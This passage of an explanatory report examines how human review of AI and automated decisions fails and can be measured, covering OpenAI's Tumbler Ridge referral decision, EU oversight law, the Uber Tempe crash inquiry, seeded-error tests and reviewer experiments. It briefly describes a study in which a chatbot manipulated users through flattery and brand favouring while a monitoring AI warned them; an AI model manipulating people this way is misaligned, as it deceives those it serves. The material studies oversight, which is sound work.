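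OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals help. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer arrested over claims that he had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the third quarter's 200.

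His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or the man may have lost nearly two months of freedom over a plan that was not real. The replies could help to settle which, because a sentence that reads as a threat by itself can turn out to be part of a story when read alongside them.

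OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the report is supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or false referrals.

### The case against a lower threshold

After a shooting, it is natural to conclude that OpenAI should report more people. The argument against this starts with how rare attackers are. Suppose that 100,000 flagged accounts include ten whose users will attack somebody. These invented figures compare two thresholds:

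| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless people referred | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that are real | 1 in 34 | 1 in 715 |

Under the looser threshold, four more attackers are referred to the police, along with 4,900 more harmless people. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do next. A phone call or a quiet check of whether the person owns a gun is a small burden, but an armed search of their home can be traumatic and sometimes dangerous. Police who receive 5,007 referrals may also start to skim them, as doctors do with drug alerts, and miss some of the seven attackers.

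Lowering the threshold, like telling reviewers to be more suspicious, increases both correct and false reports. Better information would allow more correct reports for each false one. Police may know about a firearms licence or earlier calls to an address, and other companies may also have relevant information. The Decoder reports that the Tumbler Ridge user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. This is an argument for sending some uncertain cases to an organisation that can combine such information, but only if it can check the cases discreetly.

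Privacy is a separate objection, and it applies even to reports that do no visible harm. People write to chatbots about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them, because they are writing a novel, or because somebody has hurt them. If they expect a stranger to read their words and perhaps call the police, some will stop, and these may include people whom ChatGPT would have encouraged to get help. Nobody has measured how many would stop, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could deter many people without knowing it.

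The last objection is about hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing how an episode ended makes people rate that ending as having been more likely. Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge chats now knows what the user did, but the reviewers in June 2025 did not, and they may have seen many similar accounts whose users never hurt anyone. They also could not have seen the second account. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT's last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". That conversation has no bearing on whether the June decision was reasonable.

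OpenAI has made a version of this argument in court, saying in its motion that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts, urged professional help more than 500 times, and exchanged over 10,000 messages that mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. These numbers can also count against the company. In each refusal, the model treated a request as unacceptable, so if many came from the second account, it is fair to ask why no reviewer looked at that account. However, the refusals may have had little to do with planning an attack, and the published totals don't separate them by account or subject.

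OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company told the court it does not share the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI's current policy goes further than that duty, since it allows a referral when the user has named no target. A company can reasonably do more than the law demands, but if no law sets the threshold for referral, the company can also raise it again whenever it likes. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them.

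### Which fault does the evidence support?

The public evidence best supports the view that OpenAI chose its criterion badly. The company says that its old criteria led to no referral and that its new ones would lead to one. If both statements are true, the rule made the difference, but this relies on OpenAI's own explanation. If the lawsuits are right, the investigators found the threat credible and somebody refused the referral for other reasons, so a better rule might not have helped. One terrible outcome also cannot show that the old criterion was wrong in general, because that depends on how many harmless people OpenAI would have referred to the police under a looser one.

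It is harder to tell whether the criterion was unclear. About a dozen employees discussed the case and disagreed, which a vague rule would explain. But they could also have understood the rule and disagreed about what the user meant, or agreed that the chats fell short of it and disagreed about whether to make an exception. The written criteria and the reviewers' notes from June 2025 would help show which explanation is right.

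The Journal's report implies that the employees who wanted to call the police lacked the authority to do so by themselves. Requiring a senior person's agreement can be justified, because it protects users from one alarmed reviewer and a report to the police is hard to take back. It becomes a fault if the senior person knows less about the case than the reviewer or is pursuing a different goal, such as avoiding bad publicity. The lawsuits allege that this happened, and OpenAI denies it. The evidence so far does not establish that anyone misused their authority.

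It is also not yet known whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. To prevent it, the RCMP would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously and find lawful grounds to act, and the effect of their action would have had to last eight months.

### What European law requires of a reviewer

OpenAI wrote its own rules for this review. European law sets some minimum requirements for other reviewers, mainly where an automated system makes or influences an important decision about a person.

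Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

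Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so approving whatever the computer recommends is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

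The AI Act regulates both the system and the conditions of the review. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

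Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera image against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing and border control where they consider the rule disproportionate. The second check would help if one reviewer was careless, but much less if the match was an innocent lookalike, because both reviewers could make the same mistake.

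As originally passed, the Act applied Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and border control, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already had their own safety rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so organisations should check the amended text before relying on the original dates. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018.

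### Why awareness of bias is a weak requirement

Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which can lead them to miss the AI's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they find the choice odd. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, which can lead reviewers to override the AI when it is right.

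They also object that Article 14 puts the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on the provider alone, which is the wrong organisation or at least only one of the two that should have it. A software company can put a warning in its manual, but the bias occurs in the customer's office, where staffing, targets and managers' attitudes affect it. The duty would also be difficult to enforce. To prove that a reviewer followed the system too readily, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody knows.

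A simpler reason to doubt the requirement is that a reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still not know which output is wrong. The students in Skitka and Mosier's flight simulator experiment usually followed the aid's wrong advice, although the experimenters had warned them that it could fail. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI and require both providers and deployers to follow it. That would be more useful than a warning, provided somebody keeps the standards up to date.

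### Authority that exists only on paper

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives a more practical account of what a reviewer needs. It isn't an interpretation of the law. It adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*:

- The system must give the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer must have the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
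- The reviewer must be free to override it when appropriate.
- The reviewer must intend to do the job properly, which includes caring about the people affected.

An override button satisfies the first condition but not the third. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better guidelines alone would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

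Expert advisers can also lack the authority to act. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not make the regulator change how it applied the algorithm, even if the advisers found flaws.

The fourth condition is the hardest to write into a rule, because reviewers usually want what their employer rewards. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely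 to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. These people had the power to correct an unfair system but lacked a reason to, and more authority would not have given them one.

### Ben Green's objection, and the value of an appeal

Some critics think that requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. It argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of review works, and submit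 both to public scrutiny before adopting it.

The first argument is too strong as a general claim. The child-maltreatment hotline staff noticed many of the wrong scores, and the breast-screening reviewers studied by Sossavi and colleagues corrected far more errors than they introduced. But Green's proposal depends only on review failing often enough to justify making agencies test it, and the experiments on missed errors and wrong overrides easily support that. The EDPS similarly warns against treating review as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective system.

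The main reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a named official to explain the decision, listen to facts that the computer did not have, and take responsibility for the result. Appeals can also find errors more efficiently than routine approval. Suppose an agency's system refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. If a third of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 2% of the other 9,500 do, there will be about 357 appeals, of which 167, or nearly half, will concern wrong refusals.

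The reviewer from the first worked example, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions, would do more harm than good by checking all 10,000 refusals. If the same reviewer heard only the appeals, they would correct about 67 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse about six right ones. The figures are invented, but the reason for the improvement applies generally. People who know that a decision is wrong are more likely to appeal, so errors make up a larger share of appeals than of all refusals. These people may also bring new evidence, which should raise the catch rate.

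Two-thirds of the wrongly refused applicants in this example never appeal, and in real cases they might be the people with the least time or confidence. An appeal also needs someone who knows about the decision and has a reason to contest it. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but a user it reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive. If a company doesn't report a user, the people that user might harm won't know there is a decision to contest. Appeals can correct false accusations, but they could not have corrected the decision not to report in the Tumbler Ridge case.

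Green's objection also still holds if the official who hears an appeal has no more power than a Polish job adviser. The applicant can then only discuss the decision, while the agency can cite the appeal process to defend it.

### The moral crumple zone

That defence can come at the reviewer's expense. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

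In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that US investigators criticised Uber as well as the driver, because the company's system did not adequately ensure that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

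She had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier, and had done too little to detect or prevent the predictable lapse. We can consistently hold her responsible for using her phone and Uber responsible for relying on her attention. The term "moral crumple zone" describes cases like this when only the operator faces consequences.

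How far the idea fits the Tumbler Ridge review depends on facts that are still in dispute. It would be unfair to blame the investigators if they recommended a referral and someone above them refused, or if they correctly applied a threshold that the company had chosen badly. If they had the authority to refer the account and misread plain evidence, they would deserve more of the blame. People with real control can also misuse the idea. The Alabama lawyer who added ChatGPT's citations to a motion knew that his firm's policy required him to check them, so he was not taking the blame for someone else's mistake.

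An organisation can make this kind of confusion less likely by recording the reviewer's recommendation separately from the final decision, with the name of the person who made each.

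## How do organisations investigate failures of human review?

The investigation of Uber's 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of the most detailed public accounts of a failed human review. The self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Its safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines how the safety driver's phone use, the car's software, Uber's supervision of its safety drivers and its safety culture contributed to the failure.

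### What the operator was doing

The car had spent about 39 minutes on public roads. Video from inside the car showed that, while it was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

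The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet used to note problems with the car, but its records showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The NTSB then worked out what an attentive operator could have done. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact and needed 2.1 seconds of hard braking to stop. An operator watching the road would have had a little under two seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, or longer if they had seen her from the bend. The investigators concluded that this would probably have been enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

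Many inquiries blame human error and look no further. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, say that 70% to 80% of aviation accidents involve human error. Kahn and colleagues discuss a widely repeated claim that 94% of American road crashes are due to human error alone. They quote a transport researcher who objects that blaming road users in this way implies nobody else could have prevented the crashes.

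### What the investigators found behind the error

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

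The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber expected the operator to react during that second, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. It travelled about 61 feet during the pause, then sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The software still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a crash, not just make one less severe.

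The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted automatic emergency brakes. Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

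Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Managers could have seen operators using their phones on the cabin video, but they rarely watched it, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common violations were. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

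The NTSB also examined Uber's safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. The division testing the cars had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its rules required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one. Although the investigators ruled out impairment as a cause, they treated the missing test as evidence that the company did not enforce its own rules. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test such cars.

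### What would have been lost

Before returning to public roads, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on and removed the braking pause. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If the inquiry had looked only at the operator, Uber could have replaced her and kept the braking pause and a camera that managers seldom checked. Many of the changes came out of reviews that Uber itself ran or commissioned, so the NTSB was not responsible for all of them.

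An investigation that stops at human error can also blame people for a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. That system did not use AI, but investigators could just as easily make the same mistake with one that did.

The NTSB still named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019). Visual Expert, a human factors website, called this ranking surprising because the NTSB accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation.

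That criticism is partly fair, because the ranking can leave readers remembering only the phone. But the operator put her phone in the console before the car left the garage, and a programme played on it for the whole trip. The NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Dozens of uneventful trips might explain why watching felt safe to her, but she still chose to watch. Even so, Uber needed a system that could cope with an operator who broke the rules, because it already knew that some did.

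### Sorting the causes by level

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) gives investigators a standard way to look for causes beyond the last person involved. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it because most accident databases were not based on any theory of human error, which made it hard to see what to fix. It draws on psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up.

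An investigator starts with the act closest to the accident and works upwards through four levels:

| Level | What the investigator asks | Answer for the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What did the person do wrong? | She watched a programme, against company rules, and did not brake in time |
| Preconditions | What made this more likely? | She was alone on a familiar route, monitoring automation that usually worked |
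| Unsafe supervision | What did managers do or neglect? | They rarely checked the cabin video |
| Organisational influences | Which company decisions lay behind this? | Uber had no safety department and had removed the second operator to run more cars |

At the first level, the investigator also separates errors from violations. More training may help a reviewer who misunderstands a rule, but it will do little for one who knows the rule and ignores it. HFACS further distinguishes routine violations, which managers tolerate, from exceptional ones. The evidence from Tempe is mixed on whether managers tolerated violations. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught, but it made little effort to catch anyone.

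The standard categories let an organisation compare many incidents, but it also has to classify a sample of successful reviews before drawing conclusions about causes. Suppose a hospital classifies 40 missed errors and finds that in 30 of them the reviewer was covering two queues at once. If reviewers cover two queues in 75% of all cases, missed errors are no more common in those cases than in others.

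HFACS is less useful for failures that did not begin with a person. The software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, which fits only awkwardly into HFACS as part of the operator's "technological environment". The original four levels also do not cover Arizona's regulators, although some later versions add a level for outside influences.

### Asking why each safeguard failed

Causal Analysis based on System Theory, or CAST, begins with the safeguards. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explains it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In Leveson's approach, people, software and organisations all act as controllers. Each has to keep something within safe limits, and each needs accurate feedback to do it. Applied to Tempe, the analysis has five steps:

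1. **Define the hazard.** Course materials from MIT OpenCourseWare advise students to describe the state of the whole system, not the behaviour of one part. Here, the hazard is a test car heading towards a person without slowing down in time. "The operator looks at her phone" would be a poor definition because it assumes the answer.
2. **Map the controllers.** The software and the operator control the car, supervisors control the operators, and Uber's managers control the conditions in which all of them work. Regulators can control whether and how Uber tests on public roads. The map also shows what feedback each one gets.
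3. **Ask why each safeguard failed.** The engineers' one-second pause made sense if the operator was already watching the road. An analyst would ask what made them think so, and whether anyone had told them about the operators caught using phones.
4. **Look for failures that connect.** One decision may have weakened several safeguards at once.
5. **Recommend changes and check that they work.** Since the pause depended on an attentive operator, Uber could remove the pause, monitor the operator's attention or do both, as it eventually did.

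The fourth step leads to a connection between the second operator and Uber's video checks. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually watched the cabin video only after such a report. By removing the second operator, Uber lost a second person watching the road, the person best placed to witness and report rule-breaking such as phone use, and the main trigger for video checks. An HFACS analyst could list each of these losses but might file them under different levels and miss the connection.

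CAST takes longer and relies heavily on the analyst's judgement about where to stop asking why. An organisation with hundreds of minor missed errors could classify them all with HFACS, then use CAST on the few that did serious harm.

### What a review log should record

The NTSB could check the operator's account because the car had recorded its own detections, her gaze and her use of the tablet. Many office systems record little more than a name and an approval. An investigator would need at least six things:

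| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, with its confidence and software version | Whether the AI was wrong, and whether an update has fixed the fault |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the evidence of an error was on the screen |
| Time spent on the case | Whether the reviewer could have checked it properly |
| The reviewer's first judgement, before seeing the AI's | Whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind |
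| The final decision, with the reason and who made it | Whether the reviewer or a manager made the choice |
| The later outcome | Whether the decision was right |

The second record needs to match what the reviewer saw. In Tempe, Herzberg became visible on the car's video only about two seconds before the impact. When investigators visited the road at the same time of night, they found that people could see much further than they could in the video. Anyone relying on the recording would have judged the operator too leniently. In other cases the record is missing altogether. The public account of Waymo's school-bus incident in Austin does not include what was on the reviewer's screen.

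Short review times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds, but a reviewer who keeps it open for ten minutes may be doing something else. If managers rank staff by review time, some reviewers will leave cases open to look careful, and the record will become less useful. Detailed logs are also a form of surveillance, so an organisation should decide in advance who can see them and for what purpose.

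### Why agreement rates reveal so little

Some organisations may be tempted to skip all this and track how often reviewers agree with the AI. Using the earlier symbols, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate:

agreement rate = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Even if the organisation knows *a*, it has one equation with two unknowns. The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it too can be identical for careful and careless reviewers.

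Recording first judgements helps. These two invented reviewers have the same agreement rate:

| Out of 1,000 cases | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement matched the AI's | 950 | 800 |
| First judgement differed, but the reviewer adopted the AI's answer | 10 | 160 |
| First judgement differed, and the reviewer kept it | 40 | 40 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 96% | 96% |

When they disagreed with the system, Reviewer A accepted its answer 20% of the time and Reviewer B 80% of the time. This is a good reason to look more closely at Reviewer B, but it doesn't prove that Reviewer B approves answers automatically. Reviewer B may be bad at the task and right to defer to a better system. To find out, the organisation needs cases with known answers.

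### Planting known errors

Organisations can use a seeded-error test to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The organisation prepares wrong outputs, mixes them with real cases and counts how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers miss a planted error, the organisation must block it before it affects anyone.

Suppose reviewers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, a catch rate of 65%. Another 200 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the organisation should also calculate a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

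0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

The catch rate for errors like these is therefore plausibly between about 58% and 72%. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would double to about 13 percentage points. The calculation treats the errors as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers handled most of the errors and their abilities vary widely.

Investigators can also use the result to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If the same reviewers corrected 26 real errors during the test, and they catch 65% of all errors, there were probably about 40 real errors, of which they missed about 14. Replacing 65% with the ends of the interval gives a range of 10 to 19 missed errors.

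This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose half of the 200 were obvious and half were subtle, and reviewers caught 90 of the obvious errors and 40 of the subtle ones, for the same total of 130. If 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle, reviewers will catch 0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 40%, or 50%, of them. That is well outside the interval of 58% to 72%, because the interval accounts only for chance and not for differences in difficulty between planted and real errors.

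A test with too many errors can also overstate how well reviewers perform, because people search more carefully when they often find something. If only one case in 100 contained a planted error, the organisation would need 20,000 cases to include 200 errors. The two reviewers in the workload example could properly check 180 outputs a day between them, so they would need about 111 working days.

The organisation also needs to test correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Suppose the reviewers wrongly change 3% (30 of 1,000) of the outputs known to be right. Their catch rate is then almost 22 times their wrong-override rate. For an AI that is 95% accurate, review improves decisions if this ratio exceeds 19. But the true wrong-override rate could plausibly be 4%, which would lower the ratio to about 16, so even a test of this size would leave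 some doubt about whether the review was making decisions better or worse.

### When reviewers recognise the test

Airports have tested baggage screeners with false threats for many years, using software called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message appears saying that the threat was not real, and if they let it through, they are shown what they missed. Managers can track performance continuously, and screeners practise finding objects they might otherwise never see at work.

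The measure becomes misleading if screeners learn to recognise the false images. They may see the same picture of a gun repeatedly, or notice that an object looks pasted on. Office reviewers could also learn to spot planted errors if every one used the same template or arrived on a Monday morning.

The measured catch rate can be much too high if reviewers recognise planted errors as tests. Suppose reviewers in the earlier test recognised 50 of the 200 planted errors and corrected them all. They then caught only 80 of the other 150, or 53%, compared with the reported 65%. An organisation can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were tests, or by comparing catch rates for new and reused planted errors. Using fewer tests per person also makes them harder to recognise, as when Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each coding session.

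### What public incident records leave out

An organisation can also learn from other people's failures through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm, or near harm, involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and many entries are news articles.

The database can help an organisation discover kinds of failure it has not considered, but it cannot show how often they happen. Journalists are more likely to cover a death or a famous company than a clerk who wrongly rejects a benefit claim, and some victims never learn that AI was involved. The database also omits the number of reviews. If one organisation had ten reported failures in a million reviews and another had five in 10,000, the second would have half as many entries but a reported failure rate fifty times as high.

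Many entries also contain too little about the reviewers to support an HFACS or CAST analysis. For example, the record on the Tumbler Ridge shooting includes TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), which covers the staff debate in one sentence. An investigator would want to know what the reviewers saw, which criteria they used and who made the decision.

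Records of harm also tend to omit the errors that reviewers catch. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 report of a near miss that a human reviewer stopped is an exception. Such reports are useful because they can show which safeguard worked and how close it came to failing.

### Asking reviewers how they work

Logs can show that someone approved an output without showing how they made the decision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, agreeing a plan with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

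How carefully reviewers checked the agent's code depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line, because colleagues working on a larger system would need to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewers also had to restart their review whenever they asked for a correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. The study did not measure how many errors these let through, but a company could find out by planting errors designed to slip past each one:

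| Shortcut | A planted error that would test it |
|---|---|
| Checking the agent's plan instead of what it did | Code that departs from a sensible plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | A fault that the tests do not cover |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary | A harmful change that the summary does not mention |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology | A plausible misuse of a library the reviewer does not know |

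These shortcuts are often reasonable. A good set of tests can find faults that a tired reader would miss, and checking every step could take longer than writing the code. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Matching answers are useful evidence, but much weaker if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so developers who now give agents longer tasks may supervise them differently. Dhanorkar and colleagues also relied on developers' accounts of their own work, which can be inaccurate, as the tablet records in Tempe showed. Watching developers review real changes would better test whether they do what they describe.

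Still, the interviews contain details that a log would not record. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would have shown a long, complete review, but not the developer's admission that they were a poor judge of Go code.

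## Which changes make human review work better?

Making reviewers think before they see the AI's answer can raise the catch rate, but the largest improvements have come from changing which cases people review and what evidence they have. Any remedy also needs a check on its side effects. From the accuracy formula, a change in how people review raises accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*) × (rise in catch rate) > *a* × (rise in wrong-override rate)

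If an AI is right 95% of the time, a change that adds one percentage point to the wrong-override rate must raise the catch rate by more than 19 points to reduce total errors. A reviewer who spends longer on one case also has less time for the others.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted this idea, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Their 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each pictured meal and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

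Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** the participant chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

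| | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but overall accuracy hardly changed because extra wrong overrides cancelled most of the benefit. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing. With a 95% accurate AI, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The fall from 72% to 67% is a rough estimate and could be chance, but it is a reason to measure both the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides before adopting such a design.

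Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design.

The added time depends on the form. A 30-second wait on each of 400 outputs a day adds 3.3 hours, more than a quarter of the 12 hours available to the two reviewers in the workload example. Answering first takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task. An on-demand button adds almost no time, but a hurried reviewer can click it every time without thinking.

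### Why cognitive forcing sometimes fails

Later results are less encouraging. Answering first did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed the manipulative advice 71.7% of the time without warnings, and 53.7% of the time when a second AI monitoring the conversation displayed a warning at the right moment. A third group saw the same warnings but also had to write a response, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of the group without warnings.

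With groups of 30, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences, so the writing may not have undone the warning's benefit. The experiment also measured only responses to manipulative advice, so the warnings could have made people reject good advice too.

Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. People could often find the right answer by thinking about the meal. Without AI, they found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with about 10% by guessing. They could also settle a disagreement with the AI by looking at the picture again, for example to check for a pile of rice it had overlooked. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a faint heart murmur can listen again but may still not know who is right.

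The timing of the effort may also matter. People who answer before seeing the advice have to work on the problem, but if they write a response afterwards, they can invent reasons for a choice they have already made. *AI Watchdog* suggests this invention of reasons as one untested explanation.

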